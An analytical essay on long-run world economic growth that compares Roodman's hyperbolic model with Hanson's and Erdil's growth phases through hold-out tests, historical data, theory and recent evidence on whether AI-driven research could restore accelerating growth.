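Nobody seems to have tested the two models directly against each other, though their forecasts are so far apart that it should be easy. The closest thing is a pair of hold-out tests, which fit a model to data up to a certain date and check how well it predicts later data. Hanson predicted twentieth-century growth from data up to 1900, and Roodman tested his hyperbolic model at fourteen dates. They used different data and measured their errors differently, so we can't tell from their results which model did better.

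### Roodman's hold-out test

Roodman fitted his model to GWP from 10,000 BCE to 1700 and simulated many paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual GWP in 1820 was $741 billion, at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. He repeated this for other dates between 1600 and 2019, each time fitting the model only to earlier data. Fits to data ending much before 1500 often failed, apparently because there were too few observations.

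GWP was again above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, even though the fits for those years included the earlier fast growth. It was low in 1990, 2000, 2010 and 2019.

If the model were correct, three or more of the fourteen results would land above the 90th percentile about 16% of the time, but three in a row would land there only about 1% of the time.

Runs like this count against a model because each forecast starts from actual GWP at the previous date. An underestimate for 1820 doesn't carry over into the forecast for 1870, so if that forecast is also too low, the equation is probably missing a lasting influence on growth. In Roodman's data, growth averaged 0.13% a year in the seventeenth century, 0.52% from 1700 to 1820, 0.84% from 1820 to 1870, and 2.1% from 1870 to 1913. Roodman concludes that nineteenth-century growth broke with the past and that his model isn't flexible enough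 to accommodate the Industrial Revolution.

Growth phases would explain this pattern well, because a hyperbola fitted to the farming era would underestimate growth once industry arrived, then overestimate it once growth settled at its new rate. But a hyperbola with longer-lasting shocks could explain it too. Paul Christiano, who defended the hyperbola in an exchange with Erdil in 2022, suggested that the quality of institutions and the ease of finding new technology persist from one period to the next. If so, growth could stay above the curve for a century and then below it for decades. The hold-out test is therefore good evidence against independent shocks but much weaker evidence against the hyperbola itself.

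Measurement error may also explain part of the recent run of low results. Erdil thought there was about a 20% chance that growth hasn't really slowed since 1960, because inflation is hard to measure when the goods keep changing.

### Seven more years

Roodman's series ends in 2019, so the years since then offer another test. On his central curve, with B = 0.55 and a singularity date of 2047, the economy had 28 years left in 2019 and 21 in 2026. GWP should therefore have grown by a factor of

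(28/21)^(1/0.55) ≈ 1.69

which is a rise of 69%. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) publishes yearly growth rates for the world economy. At market exchange rates, the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) gives −3.0% for 2020, then 6.5%, 3.4%, 2.8%, 2.9% and 2.9%, and a forecast of 2.6% for 2026. Together these come to a rise of 19%.

Roodman values output at purchasing power parity (PPP), which corrects for price differences between countries and gives more weight to poorer, faster-growing ones. The IMF's headline growth rates also use these weights. The Associated Press' *IMF Raises its Forecast for World Growth this Year* (2026) reports headline growth of 3.5% for 2025 and a forecast of 3.1% for 2026, about half a percentage point above the rates at market exchange rates. If the gap was similar in the other years, GWP rose by about 24%. Even without that assumption, output at PPP grew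 too slowly to match the curve. The IMF's figure for world output at PPP in current dollars, which includes inflation, rises by only 58%.

The pandemic explains little of the shortfall. Kose, Lee and Sugawara (2026), in *Global Economic Prospects*, describe the recovery as the strongest after any global recession since 1960, with output per person 10% above its 2019 level after five years. IMF projections made before the pandemic, archived in DBnomics' *World*, were also far below the hyperbola. They add up to growth of 19% between 2019 and 2024, while the central curve rises 43%.

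The table compares the central curve with phase models.

| Model or measurement | Rise in GWP, 2019 to 2026 |
| --- | --- |
| Roodman's central curve | 69% |
| Hanson's three phases, CES version | 48% |
| Steady growth, doubling every 15 years | 38% |
| Steady growth, doubling every 20 years | 27% |
| Actual, PPP weights | about 24% |
| Actual, market exchange rates | 19% |

Hanson's model also does badly, even with De Long's adjustment for new goods, which raises the actual figures to about 30%. Steady growth with a 20-year doubling time comes closest, but anyone who chooses that doubling time today already knows about the slow growth of recent decades.

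The 69% comes from the model's central curve, but the model's full distribution is very wide. We can estimate its width using X = GWP^(−B), which falls towards zero as GWP approaches infinity. If we set X to 1 in 2019, the model's typical path takes it to about 0.76 in 2026, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. Actual growth of 19% to 24% puts X at about 0.9, roughly one standard deviation above the typical path. This estimate places GWP in 2026 near the 15th percentile of the model's paths, which would be unremarkable on its own but matters mainly because the four previous results were also low.

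The gap will also get harder to explain as bad luck, because the central curve's growth rate rises from 8.7% in 2026 to more than 11% in 2030.

### The contest that Christiano proposed

Christiano suggested comparing the two models directly. Every hundred years, someone would fit both to history up to that point and use each to produce a probability distribution for GWP a century later. The model with the higher total log score would win.

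The log score of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. A forecast that gave the outcome a 50% chance scores −0.7, while one that gave it a 5% chance scores −3.0. The score therefore heavily penalizes confident forecasts that turn out wrong. Adding log scores is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so the model with the highest total is the one under which the whole history was most probable.

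Suppose the question in 1700 had been whether GWP would reach at least $741 billion by 1820. Roodman's model gave that about a 5% chance, for a score of −3.0. A phase model would probably have done worse. By 1700, foraging had lasted 8.9 doublings and farming about 7.2. From these figures, Erdil's method gives a chance of 16.1/(16.1 + r) that the farming phase would last another r doublings. At farming's growth rate, 120 years is only 0.13 of a doubling, so the chance of a new phase starting by 1820 was about 0.8%. Even if a new phase had guaranteed enough growth, the phase model would have scored −4.8.

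A phase model could make up much of that difference in recent decades. If it assigned a 50% probability to growth as slow as that from 2019 to 2026, it would score −0.7 for those years, against about −1.9 for the hyperbola. These calculations are rough, and a forecaster in 1700 who treated the faster growth since 1500 as the start of a new phase would have done better. Still, the calculations suggest that the two models' scores could be close in a full test.

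Christiano expected the hyperbola to win, even though it unrealistically assumes independent shocks. One reason was that Hanson's models have eight adjustable parameters and Roodman's has four. Extra parameters make it easier to fit known data without necessarily improving predictions, so Christiano was not surprised that eight could remove most of the runs of errors seen with the hyperbola. Under the Bayesian information criterion, a common rule for penalizing extra parameters, a model with four more parameters must make the 54 data points about 3,000 times as probable to score equally well. The rule can't be applied to Hanson's curves without first adding random shocks, since each curve is a single path with no probabilities attached.

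Christiano had also tried fitting sums of exponentials. He found that the parameters were completely different for each population he studied, and that a fit to data up to a given year predicted the following century badly. But he thought these tests had limited value until someone who believed in phases wrote down a formal model, because otherwise a critic has to guess what the phase model would have predicted. He offered to let Erdil choose the period, region and data.

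Erdil replied by sketching a model with five parameters. One sets the average number of doublings in a phase, two describe how much faster each new phase is than the last, one sets the size of yearly fluctuations, and one controls how smooth the transitions are. That removes most of the handicap, but he didn't work the model out in full.

Christiano also proposed drawing about ten random histories from Roodman's model, which has no phases, and fitting Hanson's formula to each. He guessed that these histories would look about as much like a series of phases as real history does. If so, Hanson's close fit to real history would be weak evidence that phases exist. Erdil agreed that the experiment was worth doing and said he would try some simulations when he had time.

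Erdil wasn't sure that a log score was the right measure, since most of it comes from ordinary centuries and he wanted to predict sudden breaks. He proposed scoring both models on a narrower question, which is how likely GWP is to grow more than eightfold over the next period as long as its latest doubling took.

Under steady exponential growth, GWP would only double. On a smooth hyperbola with B = 0.55, it would grow by a factor of

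(2 − 2^0.55)^(−1/0.55) ≈ 3.1

A smooth curve would need a B of almost 0.9 to grow eightfold, so the question is a good way to distinguish sudden breaks from the gradual acceleration that Roodman estimates.

The trouble is that the answer has rarely been yes. In Roodman's series, it is yes in 1500, 1700, 1820 and 1870. The doubling that ended in 1700, for example, took about 290 years, and GWP grew more than sixtyfold in the next 290. By 1913 the answer is no. But all four cases get their growth from the Industrial Revolution, so they amount to one event. Erdil counted the arrival of farming as a second. Christiano counted one at most, because the population figures for early farming are close to guesswork. He also thought the scores would depend heavily on each model's settings.

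Neither of them seems to have run the contest or published any simulations.

### Britain before and after 1781

In Hanson's fit, the switch to industry takes centuries, which seems too gradual for a phase change. Erdil attributed this to industry spreading from Britain and the Netherlands to the rest of Europe, then to Japan and elsewhere. World growth would then rise slowly even if each country switched quickly. Britain is a good test of this explanation because it was among the first countries to industrialize.

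Christiano cited a reconstruction of British output in which growth averaged 0.6% a year from 1476 to 1781, then 2% until the early 1900s. The rate varied within both periods. It was closer to 1% around 1781 and passed 3% later in the twentieth century.

These figures are hard to reconcile with a sharp phase change. At 0.6% a year, output doubles in about 116 years, compared with 909 years in Hanson's farming phase. Britain was growing about eight times as fast as a typical farming society for three centuries before industry supposedly took over. Some of this growth was recovery from the Black Death, but Christiano said growth was still fast when measured from the peak before the plague to the peak after it.

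If the second period ends in 1910, the hyperbola that reproduces both averages has a B of about 0.57. It puts growth in 1781 at 1.05% a year, very close to the figure in the data. The match is suggestive, since the curve was fitted only to the two averages. But the same curve puts growth at 4.5% a year by 1910 and reaches its singularity, where output becomes infinite, in about 1949. So Britain's record, like the world's, fits a hyperbola rather well through industrialization and very badly afterwards.

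Erdil also asked how a hyperbola could explain two centuries of roughly constant growth in output per person in the United States and Britain. Christiano answered that Britain's growth had not been constant. Its output per person rose from £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so growth was about 0.8% a year in the first century and 1.6% in the second. He preferred Britain to the United States as an example because American growth also reflected catching up and expansion into new territory. He conceded that hyperbolic models would have predicted roughly a fourfold acceleration instead of a twofold one, and that the slowdown since 1960 was a bigger problem for these models.

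Erdil placed the British transition between the first half of the seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars in 1815. He had relied partly on a sharp break in British output per person in the mid-seventeenth century, around the time of the English Civil War. But total output shows no such break, and he accepted that the war might have distorted a smoother trend. He agreed that the British figures were evidence for a smoother model, such as a hyperbola, and said the picture was less clear than he had thought. He also accepted that a sum of exponentials didn't capture the transitions he had in mind, and that the hyperbola might well get the better log score.

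He still wouldn't trust a hyperbola to estimate the chance of a sudden jump in growth, which he was trying to forecast. His belief in phases came more from general history than from GWP data. Cities grew, families shrank and political systems changed around the same time as output took off, which he took as a sign of a real discontinuity.

Christiano would handle runs of errors by adding a term to the hyperbola that sets how strongly luck in one period carries over into the next. Erdil objected to this too, because he thought it dangerous to tune such a term to recent history and then forecast the next 50 or 100 years. He has a point, because the term determines whether the present slowdown fades within a decade or lasts for a century, and the data contain very few slowdowns to estimate it from. A shock that lasts two centuries is also hard to distinguish from a growth phase, so adding the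 term makes the two models more alike.

### Can a hyperbola create the illusion of phases?

Ron Nielsen argues in *Mathematical Analysis of the Historical Economic Growth* that the phases don't exist. He thinks even experienced researchers have been misled because a hyperbola looks like a slow part joined to a fast part.

Plotting hyperbolic growth on ordinary axes does create the illusion of a takeoff. A hyperbola with B = 1 and a singularity date of 2000 reaches a tenth of its final height in the year 1000 if the graph ends in 1900, but not until 1900 if the graph ends in 1990. The apparent takeoff moves by nine centuries, though the curve is the same. But this can't explain Hanson's phases, because he compares growth rates, which don't depend on how one draws the graph.

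Growth rates also test Nielsen's claim better. His curve for the world has B = 1 and reaches infinity in 1972, so its growth rate in any year is 1/(1972 − t). The table compares the curve's average growth with growth in Roodman's series, which relies largely on the same estimates by Maddison for these centuries.

| Period | Growth in the data (% a year) | Growth on Nielsen's curve (% a year) |
| --- | --- | --- |
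| 1500–1600 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1600–1700 | 0.13 | 0.31 |
| 1700–1820 | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| 1820–1870 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| 1870–1913 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 1913–1940 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| 1940–1960 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

The curve fits the data better than one might expect. Growth quadrupled after 1700, but this looks like a takeoff mostly because growth in the seventeenth century was unusually slow. Growth was close to the curve from 1700 to 1870, then well above it until 1913, and fell far below it after 1940. Nielsen fitted the curve to data up to 1955, so its agreement with growth from 1700 to 1870 is much weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be.

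Nielsen was mainly arguing against unified growth theory, the economist Oded Galor's account in which economies stagnated for a long time and then suddenly began to grow. Nielsen therefore looked for shifts from stagnation to growth and didn't count shifts from slower to faster growth. His test is largely irrelevant to Hanson's model because farming economies in that model grow slowly but never stagnate.

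Maddison's data also have gaps between the years 1 and 1000 and between 1000 and 1500. Nielsen acknowledges that the data don't allow detailed analysis before 1500. There are so few early observations that a curve and a pair of phases can both fit them all closely.

Nielsen's regional results are harder to reconcile with a single law. He fits each region over a different period, and the singularity dates range from 1897 for the former Soviet Union to 2040 for Asia. Hyperbolas with different singularity dates don't add up to a hyperbola, so the regions and the world can't all follow the law exactly. Africa needs two curves. The first would have reached infinity in 2473, but in about 1820 growth switched to a second curve with a singularity date of 1972. Nielsen links this switch to colonization and describes it as a transition "from growth to growth", but it would still count as a phase change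 in Hanson's or Erdil's sense.

The world curve also ends with a phase change, since Nielsen describes world growth as now approximately exponential. His paper is therefore better evidence that there was no sharp takeoff around 1800 than that growth is still hyperbolic.

### The same ambiguity in AI progress

The two models are hard to separate even with better data. The same question arises about recent progress in artificial intelligence (AI), which researchers have measured far more closely than anyone measured the medieval economy.

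METR, an organization that tests AI systems, measures each system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system has a 50% chance of completing. Task length is judged by how long a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimates that the time horizon doubled about every seven months over 2019–2025, but every 131 days in data since 2023 and every 89 days in data since 2024. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent systems by up to 20%, so the 89-day estimate may be somewhat too short.

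A single break could produce the three figures as easily as steady acceleration could. Suppose the doubling time was seven months until the start of 2024 and three months from then on. A trend fitted to data since 2023 would include data from both periods and give a doubling time in between.

The two explanations predict different doubling times. On a hyperbola, the doubling time falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the singularity date, because the growth rate is 1/(B(T − t)). If the doubling time was seven months in 2022 and 89 days in early 2025, that line reaches zero in about 2027, and the doubling time should have fallen to about a month by mid-2026. If the trend had instead broken once, the doubling time would still have been about three months. METR can't yet tell which is right, because it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best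 systems reached that length by May 2026.

The research group Epoch AI combines results from many tests into one score, its Capabilities Index. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, it estimates that the best score rose about 90% faster after a break in April 2024 than before it, at about 15 points a year. A later estimate, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year since September 2024. If progress were still accelerating, the later figure should be higher, so this looks more like one break than a continuing curve. But two straight lines will usually fit a gently bending curve better than one does, so a better fit with two lines doesn't by itself show that progress sped up suddenly in April 2024.

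Pedersen, in *The Singularity Will Occur on a Tuesday*, fits hyperbolas to five measures of AI progress: scores on MMLU (a test of general knowledge), the amount of text a dollar buys, the time between major releases, the share of code written with the assistant Copilot, and the number of research papers on "emergent" behavior. Only the number of papers follows a hyperbola. Pedersen takes this as a sign of excitement among researchers, since the other measures improve at a steady pace. But the data are sparse, and the test scores and the share of code could never have followed a hyperbola for long, because they stop at 100% however quickly the underlying ability improves.

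## Checking whether the cause of the acceleration still operates

A forecaster also has to ask what made growth speed up and whether that cause still operates, because the record alone can't show whether growth follows a hyperbola or a series of phases. The usual explanation is a feedback loop in which people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports a larger population. But since the late nineteenth century, people in rich countries have had fewer children as they grew richer, which broke the link from output to population. Whether acceleration can resume depends largely on whether something else can replace that link.

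### How the loop works

Kremer built his model of the loop on two assumptions. The first, from Thomas Malthus, is that population grows until income per person falls back to subsistence, so technology determines how many people the land can support. The second is that a person's chance of inventing something does not depend on the size of the population. Twice as many people therefore make twice as many inventions, and because everyone can use the same idea, technology improves twice as fast.

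Land is fixed, so adding people lowers output per person. Kremer gives one-third as a generous estimate of land's share of output. At that share, population can rise eightfold after technology doubles before income is back at subsistence, because the cube root of 8 is 2. Population then grows three times as fast as technology. With p for population and g for each person's research productivity, this gives

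growth rate of technology = g·p

growth rate of population = 3·g·p

The second equation is the hyperbolic law with a scale exponent B of 1.

The loop can keep accelerating growth even if new ideas get much harder to find. Suppose each doubling of technology makes the next 1% improvement twice as hard to find. The doubling also brings eight times as many people to search for it, so technology grows four times as fast as before. B falls from 1 to 2/3, but growth is still hyperbolic. The acceleration would stop only if each doubling of technology made further improvements at least eight times as hard to find.

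### Why steady growth has to be assumed

Roodman shows the same acceleration in an economy with four inputs: labor, capital, human capital (people's skills) and technology. It starts with one unit of each and produces one unit of output per year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to add one unit to every input. Doubling labor, capital and skills is like building a second copy of the economy, so it doubles output. Doubling technology doubles output again, to four units per year.

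Output is now four times as large, so reinvestment is too, and each input rises by 4 units, from 2 to 6. Tripling both the conventional inputs and technology multiplies output by nine, to 36. In the next generation each input rises by 36, to 42, and output reaches 1,764. Output has grown by factors of 4, 9 and 49 in successive generations.

If technology had stayed at 1, output would have grown exponentially, from 1 to 2, 4 and 8. Growth accelerates because an idea has to be developed only once, however many factories use it. A continuous version of this economy has a B of 0.5, close to the 0.55 that Roodman estimated from history.

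Most economic models avoid this result by setting the growth rates of some inputs outside the model. In Robert Solow's growth model, output pays for capital and skills, but labor and technology grow at rates the economist chooses. Extra machines add less and less when workers and technology don't keep pace, so the economy settles into a steady growth rate. Roodman compares technology in this model to a dragging anchor that limits a ship's speed. The model fits the past century well, but it implies that a society's wealth has no effect on how fast its technology improves.

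Roodman finds that if output is reinvested in every input, steady growth essentially never occurs. Davidson looked at the models economists use to project GWP to 2100 and found that most assume technology improves at a constant rate. The steady growth in those projections comes from that assumption, so forecasters shouldn't count it as theoretical evidence against acceleration.

### Five regions cut off by the sea

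Kremer also compared regions to test whether a larger population produces more ideas. When the ice age ended, around 10,000 BCE, rising seas flooded the land bridges between the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. The regions had almost no contact until about 1500. If more people produce more ideas, the largest regions, which presumably started with the most people, should have advanced the most.

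By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology. Next came the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars, and then Australia, whose people were hunter-gatherers. The Tasmanians had no boomerangs, spear-throwers or means of making fire, and had lost the ability to make bone tools. The inhabitants of Flinders Island had died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut them off.

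There are 24 ways to rank four regions, so the chance that the technology ranking would match the land area ranking by luck is 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. But five cases are very few, and the regions differed in more than population. Davidson notes that Eurasia seems to have started with better plants and animals to domesticate than Australia, which might be enough to explain why Australians didn't take up farming.

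The model does worse at predicting actual population densities. Kremer chose the strength of the link from people to ideas so that the model matches the Old World's density, then calculated densities for the other regions. The table shows his results, plus a figure for Flinders Island calculated from the same formula.

| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km² around 1500 | Model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
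| Old World | 84 | 4.85 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018–0.074 | 0.031 |
| Flinders Island | 0.0068 | 0 | 0.031 |

The model predicts less than a sixth of the Americas' actual density. It also requires population growth to respond to population about six times as strongly as it does in Kremer's regression on world data. With the regression's value, the Old World would have grown from 2.6 million people to only about 3 million by 1500, when it had about 400 million. So the comparison is decent evidence that larger populations advance faster, but poor evidence for the exact law.

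Industry began in Britain, though China and India had many times as many people. This doesn't contradict Kremer's model. If ideas can spread between countries, even slowly, the model doesn't predict that the most populous country will lead. Kremer points out that Belgium is richer than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) because it is better at using technology from everywhere, not because it has invented more. He also allows that people may invent more when they are richer, in which case a populous, poor country could produce fewer ideas than a smaller, richer one.

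This reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because all of Europe, Asia and Africa then count as a single case. It also doesn't explain why industrialization began when it did. If something particular to Britain mattered, the same world population could have industrialized centuries earlier or later.

### How the link from output to people broke

In the simplest version of the model, population adjusts immediately to any improvement in technology, but real populations can grow only so fast. If technology improves by 0.3% a year, population growth of 0.9% a year is enough to keep incomes at subsistence. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, population would have to grow by 4.5% a year, more than twice the fastest rate the world has ever reached. Population therefore falls behind, and income per person rises.

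Based on studies of fertility, Kremer assumes that population growth rises with income in poor societies but falls with it in rich ones. When wages are higher, parents give up more income for the time they spend raising children, and they may choose to have fewer children and educate each one better. Accelerating growth eventually raises incomes to the point where people have smaller families, so in Kremer's model the feedback loop itself causes the demographic transition.

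Davidson's 2021 report is the most thorough attempt to work out what this means for forecasts. He calls an input "accumulable" if more output leads to more of it. Capital and technology are still accumulable, but he argues that labor stopped being accumulable in developed countries around 1880. Since then, more output has made people richer instead of increasing the population.

The demographic transition isn't enough on its own to stop the acceleration. The table below shows this with a modified version of Roodman's example that gives labor, capital and skills equal weight. "Harder ideas" means that doubling technology takes 16 times as much accumulated research.

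| What output pays for | Output in successive generations |
| --- | --- |
| All four inputs | 1, 4, 36, 1,764 |
| All but labor | 1, 3.2, 15, 156 |
| All four inputs, harder ideas | 1, 2.4, 6.3, 19 |
| All but labor, harder ideas | 1, 1.9, 3.5, 6.2 |

Output growth speeds up in every row except the last, where it slows from 89% to 84% and then to 80%. The acceleration stops only when the labor force is fixed and ideas also get harder to find.

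Strong evidence shows that ideas get harder to find. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites work by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. Roodman notes that it is getting more expensive to keep up with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. But the third row of the table shows that harder ideas don't stop the acceleration as long as output still pays for all the other inputs, including labor.

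### What models without the link predict

Davidson thinks the best explanation for steady growth when output no longer produces more people is a balance between a growing number of researchers and ideas that get harder to find. Economists call such models semi-endogenous. In the version by Charles Jones that Kremer discusses, technology grows at a rate proportional to population growth. With the values Kremer chose, 1% population growth sustains 2% growth in technology. In this model, if population growth halved, technology growth would eventually halve too, and if population stopped growing, technology growth would fall towards zero.

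Davidson argues that such models can explain the whole record. The loop drove hyperbolic growth while labor was accumulable, and growth settled near a constant rate after the demographic transition. Hyperbolic models overpredict output per person in the richest countries from about 1900 and GWP from about 1960. Davidson takes these errors to mean that the models work only while labor is accumulable, not that the loop never existed. On this view, a forecaster should use models without the link from output to people unless something makes labor grow with output again. Since the United Nations expects population growth to slow, these models predict that growth in output per person will slow too.

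This fits the dates fairly well. The growth rates of world population and GWP peaked in the 1960s, long after growth in the richest countries had stopped accelerating. But economists built these models to match patterns they already knew, so the match is weak evidence for the models. Davidson for this reason warns against trusting them too much, and he accepts that important structural changes also occurred around the Industrial Revolution.

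Roodman points out that population growth in the United States fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while output per person kept growing at about the same rate. If population growth sets the pace, growth in output per person should have slowed too. It probably didn't partly because the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. Davidson says that number has grown exponentially for the past 80 years. A rising share of the population in research can make up for slower population growth for a long time, but not indefinitely.

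Some economists have tried to explain steady growth without relying on population. Davidson found that most of their models work only if some parameter has exactly the right value, and that the slightest change makes growth explode or die out. One exception is a model by Pietro Peretto in which new firms keep growth steady by continually spreading research spending more thinly, but the model also implies that banning new firms would make output infinite at a finite date. Davidson is about 75% confident that growth in the human population ultimately explains the steady growth in output per person.

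If he is right, Roodman's median date of 2047 depends on output still producing more labor, and a forecaster can't use it to predict when that will be true again.

### AI as a replacement for people

Davidson thinks advanced AI could restore the link between output and the supply of labor. If AI systems could do the work of both ordinary workers and researchers, more output would pay for more AI systems, which would produce more ideas and more output. Output could then expand the supply of labor again, because companies can build computers much faster than people can raise children.

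In the table above, this moves the economy from the last row to the third, where growth accelerates even though ideas get harder to find. In this example, the acceleration would resume if machines did more than a quarter of the work, so full automation isn't necessary. That threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the remaining human work doesn't hold everything else back.

The new loop might also be much weaker than the old one. The smooth version of the third row has a B of 0.2, at which an economy that started at 3% growth would take about 167 years to reach its singularity date. For that date to be much earlier, automation would also have to raise the growth rate sharply at the start, which would itself be a phase change. So even if AI restores hyperbolic growth, the B that Roodman estimated from the past 12,000 years may not apply.

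Davidson also points out that many models designed for the recent period of steady growth predict growth above 30% a year once capital can replace labor. He concludes that such growth by 2100 is plausible but far from certain, as is stagnation.

A later paper, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026), works out when the new loop would be strong enough to make growth explosive. In its model, research in one industry can help research in others, and higher output can pay for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to a singularity within six years. This result depends on the full automation of software research, which is a very large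 assumption.

### What could hold the new loop back

The main objection to this account is that AI may speed up some work enormously while other work limits total output. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *AGI is still 30 years away*, the AI forecaster Tamay Besiroglu compares the term "intelligence explosion" to calling the Industrial Revolution a "horsepower explosion", when changes in farming, transport, law, finance and cities also mattered. Besiroglu still expects explosive growth eventually, but he doesn't think intelligence alone would cause it.

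Cunningham and colleagues show how such a bottleneck works within AI research itself. Suppose training a system involves two processes that each use 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process ten times as efficient cuts the total from 100 units to 55, but even infinite efficiency would cut it only to 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Progress would speed up for a while and then stall unless AI learned to improve the other process too.

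Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. This is surely right, but the disagreement is then about how quickly AI will take them over.

Human judgment may be one of the last bottlenecks to disappear. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent AI systems generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimization problem, but solve few complex debugging problems. Optimization problems are easy to automate because a computer can check every attempt. It is much harder to check whether a research direction is worth pursuing.

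Experiments also require computing power, which AI researchers can't replace by thinking harder. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for the final training of its products, and the rest for experiments. If more researchers are of little use without more experiments, a million AI researchers might achieve much less than we would expect from their number. One attempt to measure how well researchers can substitute for computing power was inconclusive.

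*Lossy self-improvement*, a post on the blog Interconnects, argues more broadly that friction will weaken the loop. It predicts that AI systems will become central to AI development, but that repetition and waste will increase as companies add computing power and AI agents. In retrospect, progress would then look closer to linear than exponential. This is plausible, since large human organizations have the same trouble. But friction would have to grow quickly to cancel the gain from each new generation of AI.

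In a July 2026 note for METR, the economists Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, say the evidence for any of these bottlenecks isn't overwhelming. They say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration in AI capabilities.

### How strong is the new loop so far?

Cunningham and colleagues offer a rough test. They ask whether AI progress would keep speeding up if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. It is the same condition as B above 0, applied to the efficiency of AI algorithms instead of GWP. It holds if

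return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of efficiency on AI > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. For the last term they use 6.5, which means doubling efficiency raises Epoch AI's Capabilities Index by about 4.5 points. The middle term is the increase in research productivity from a one-point rise in the index, and it must exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

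They estimate that the actual increase has been around 9% since the launch of coding agents, which makes the product about 0.59. They conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though it seems to be getting stronger. Even feedback of 0.59, if it stayed constant, would eventually multiply the effect of growth in research inputs by 1/(1 − 0.59), or about 2.4. The multiplier would be infinite if the increase were 15% a point.

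The 9% is the least certain number. It relies on AI companies' reports of how much their engineers have gained, and Cunningham and colleagues list very different figures. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic reported a roughly fourfold gain for one of its 2026 systems. If the gains built up over a year, in which the index rises about 15 points, the fourfold figure would mean about 9% per point and the survey figures only 2% to 5%. People also often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

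The return to research is also uncertain, because one recent estimate puts the improvement in algorithmic efficiency at tenfold a year instead of threefold. Changing only that number would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the loop would already sustain itself. But tenfold progress is inconsistent with the 6.5. Combined with training compute that grows four- or fivefold a year, it would raise the index by about 25 points a year, compared with the actual 15. Lowering the 6.5 to match the actual rise puts the threshold at about 12%, which is still above 9%, so the conclusion holds under this particular change.

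It is less secure once the feedback loop includes revenue. Better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more chips. Cunningham and colleagues leave this out of their main estimate because they expect larger economic effects to take longer. By their formula, revenue would supply the missing 0.41 if each extra point on the index raised an AI company's budget by about 6.4%. They report that these companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, which comes to more than 7% per index point.

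That would be just enough, but the calculation attributes all revenue growth to better AI. Some of it comes from customers who are only now adopting AI they could have used earlier. AI companies also depend largely on investors for their budgets, and no industry can triple its revenue every year for long without outgrowing the economy that pays for it. The loop could plausibly sustain itself for a few years within the AI industry without doing so in the world economy.

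GWP depends on the whole economy, and AI that gets better at improving AI may not get equally good at running a hospital or building houses. Cunningham and colleagues therefore treat these as separate abilities, and show that the first can accelerate without the second. They cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise their firms' output by 0.8% over the next three years. Executives are not experts on future AI, but their answers about the past suggest that AI has so far done little to restore the link between output and labor.

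## Whether a phase change can be seen coming

Three signs might give a forecaster advance notice of a phase change. The first is the fitted curve's singularity date, which may be roughly when the old law stops working. The others are a change in how an economy responds to shocks and a small sector that grows much faster than the rest of the economy.

### What a predicted infinity means

In 2001, Johansen and Sornette thought it remarkable that population and the economy both pointed to a change of regime in 2052, give or take ten years, but the agreement is weaker than it looks. A simple power law fitted to population since the year 0 gave 2078. When they added a wave whose cycles get shorter as the date approaches, the best fit gave 2056 and a second solution gave 2079. The ten-year margin comes from refitting this curve with a few data points added or removed at either end. Seven of the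 eight versions gave similar results, and the exception used data only up to 1970, about when population growth peaked.

For world output, they plotted De Long's figures against three dates chosen in advance (2040, 2050 and 2060) and found that the curve fit the data well with each. Their economic date comes from the Dow Jones share index, extended back to 1790. Their best fit puts the singularity in 2053, but they had discarded most of the other fits because of implausible parameter values. They didn't adjust the index for inflation, arguing that taking logarithms deals with it, but logarithms don't remove an acceleration in prices. American prices rose little in the nineteenth century and a great deal in the twentieth, so inflation probably explains part of the upward bend.

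The same fit also predicted that the Dow would rise from about 11,000 in 2000 to between 36,000 and 40,000 in 2018–2020, and to 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. From there, it would have had to rise 150% in about two years to reach 100,000 in 2026.

Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had already slowed, but they argued that friction and finite size always round off singularities in nature. A coin spinning on a table, for example, rotates faster and faster until air drag and contact with the table stop it. On this view, the slowdown since 1970 meant that the transition had already begun, about 80 years before the predicted date.

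This may be right, but it makes the theory hard to test, because both continued acceleration and a slowdown would support it. Their scenarios for what comes next include a severe recession, an economy in balance with the Earth's resources, and renewed acceleration if people colonize other planets.

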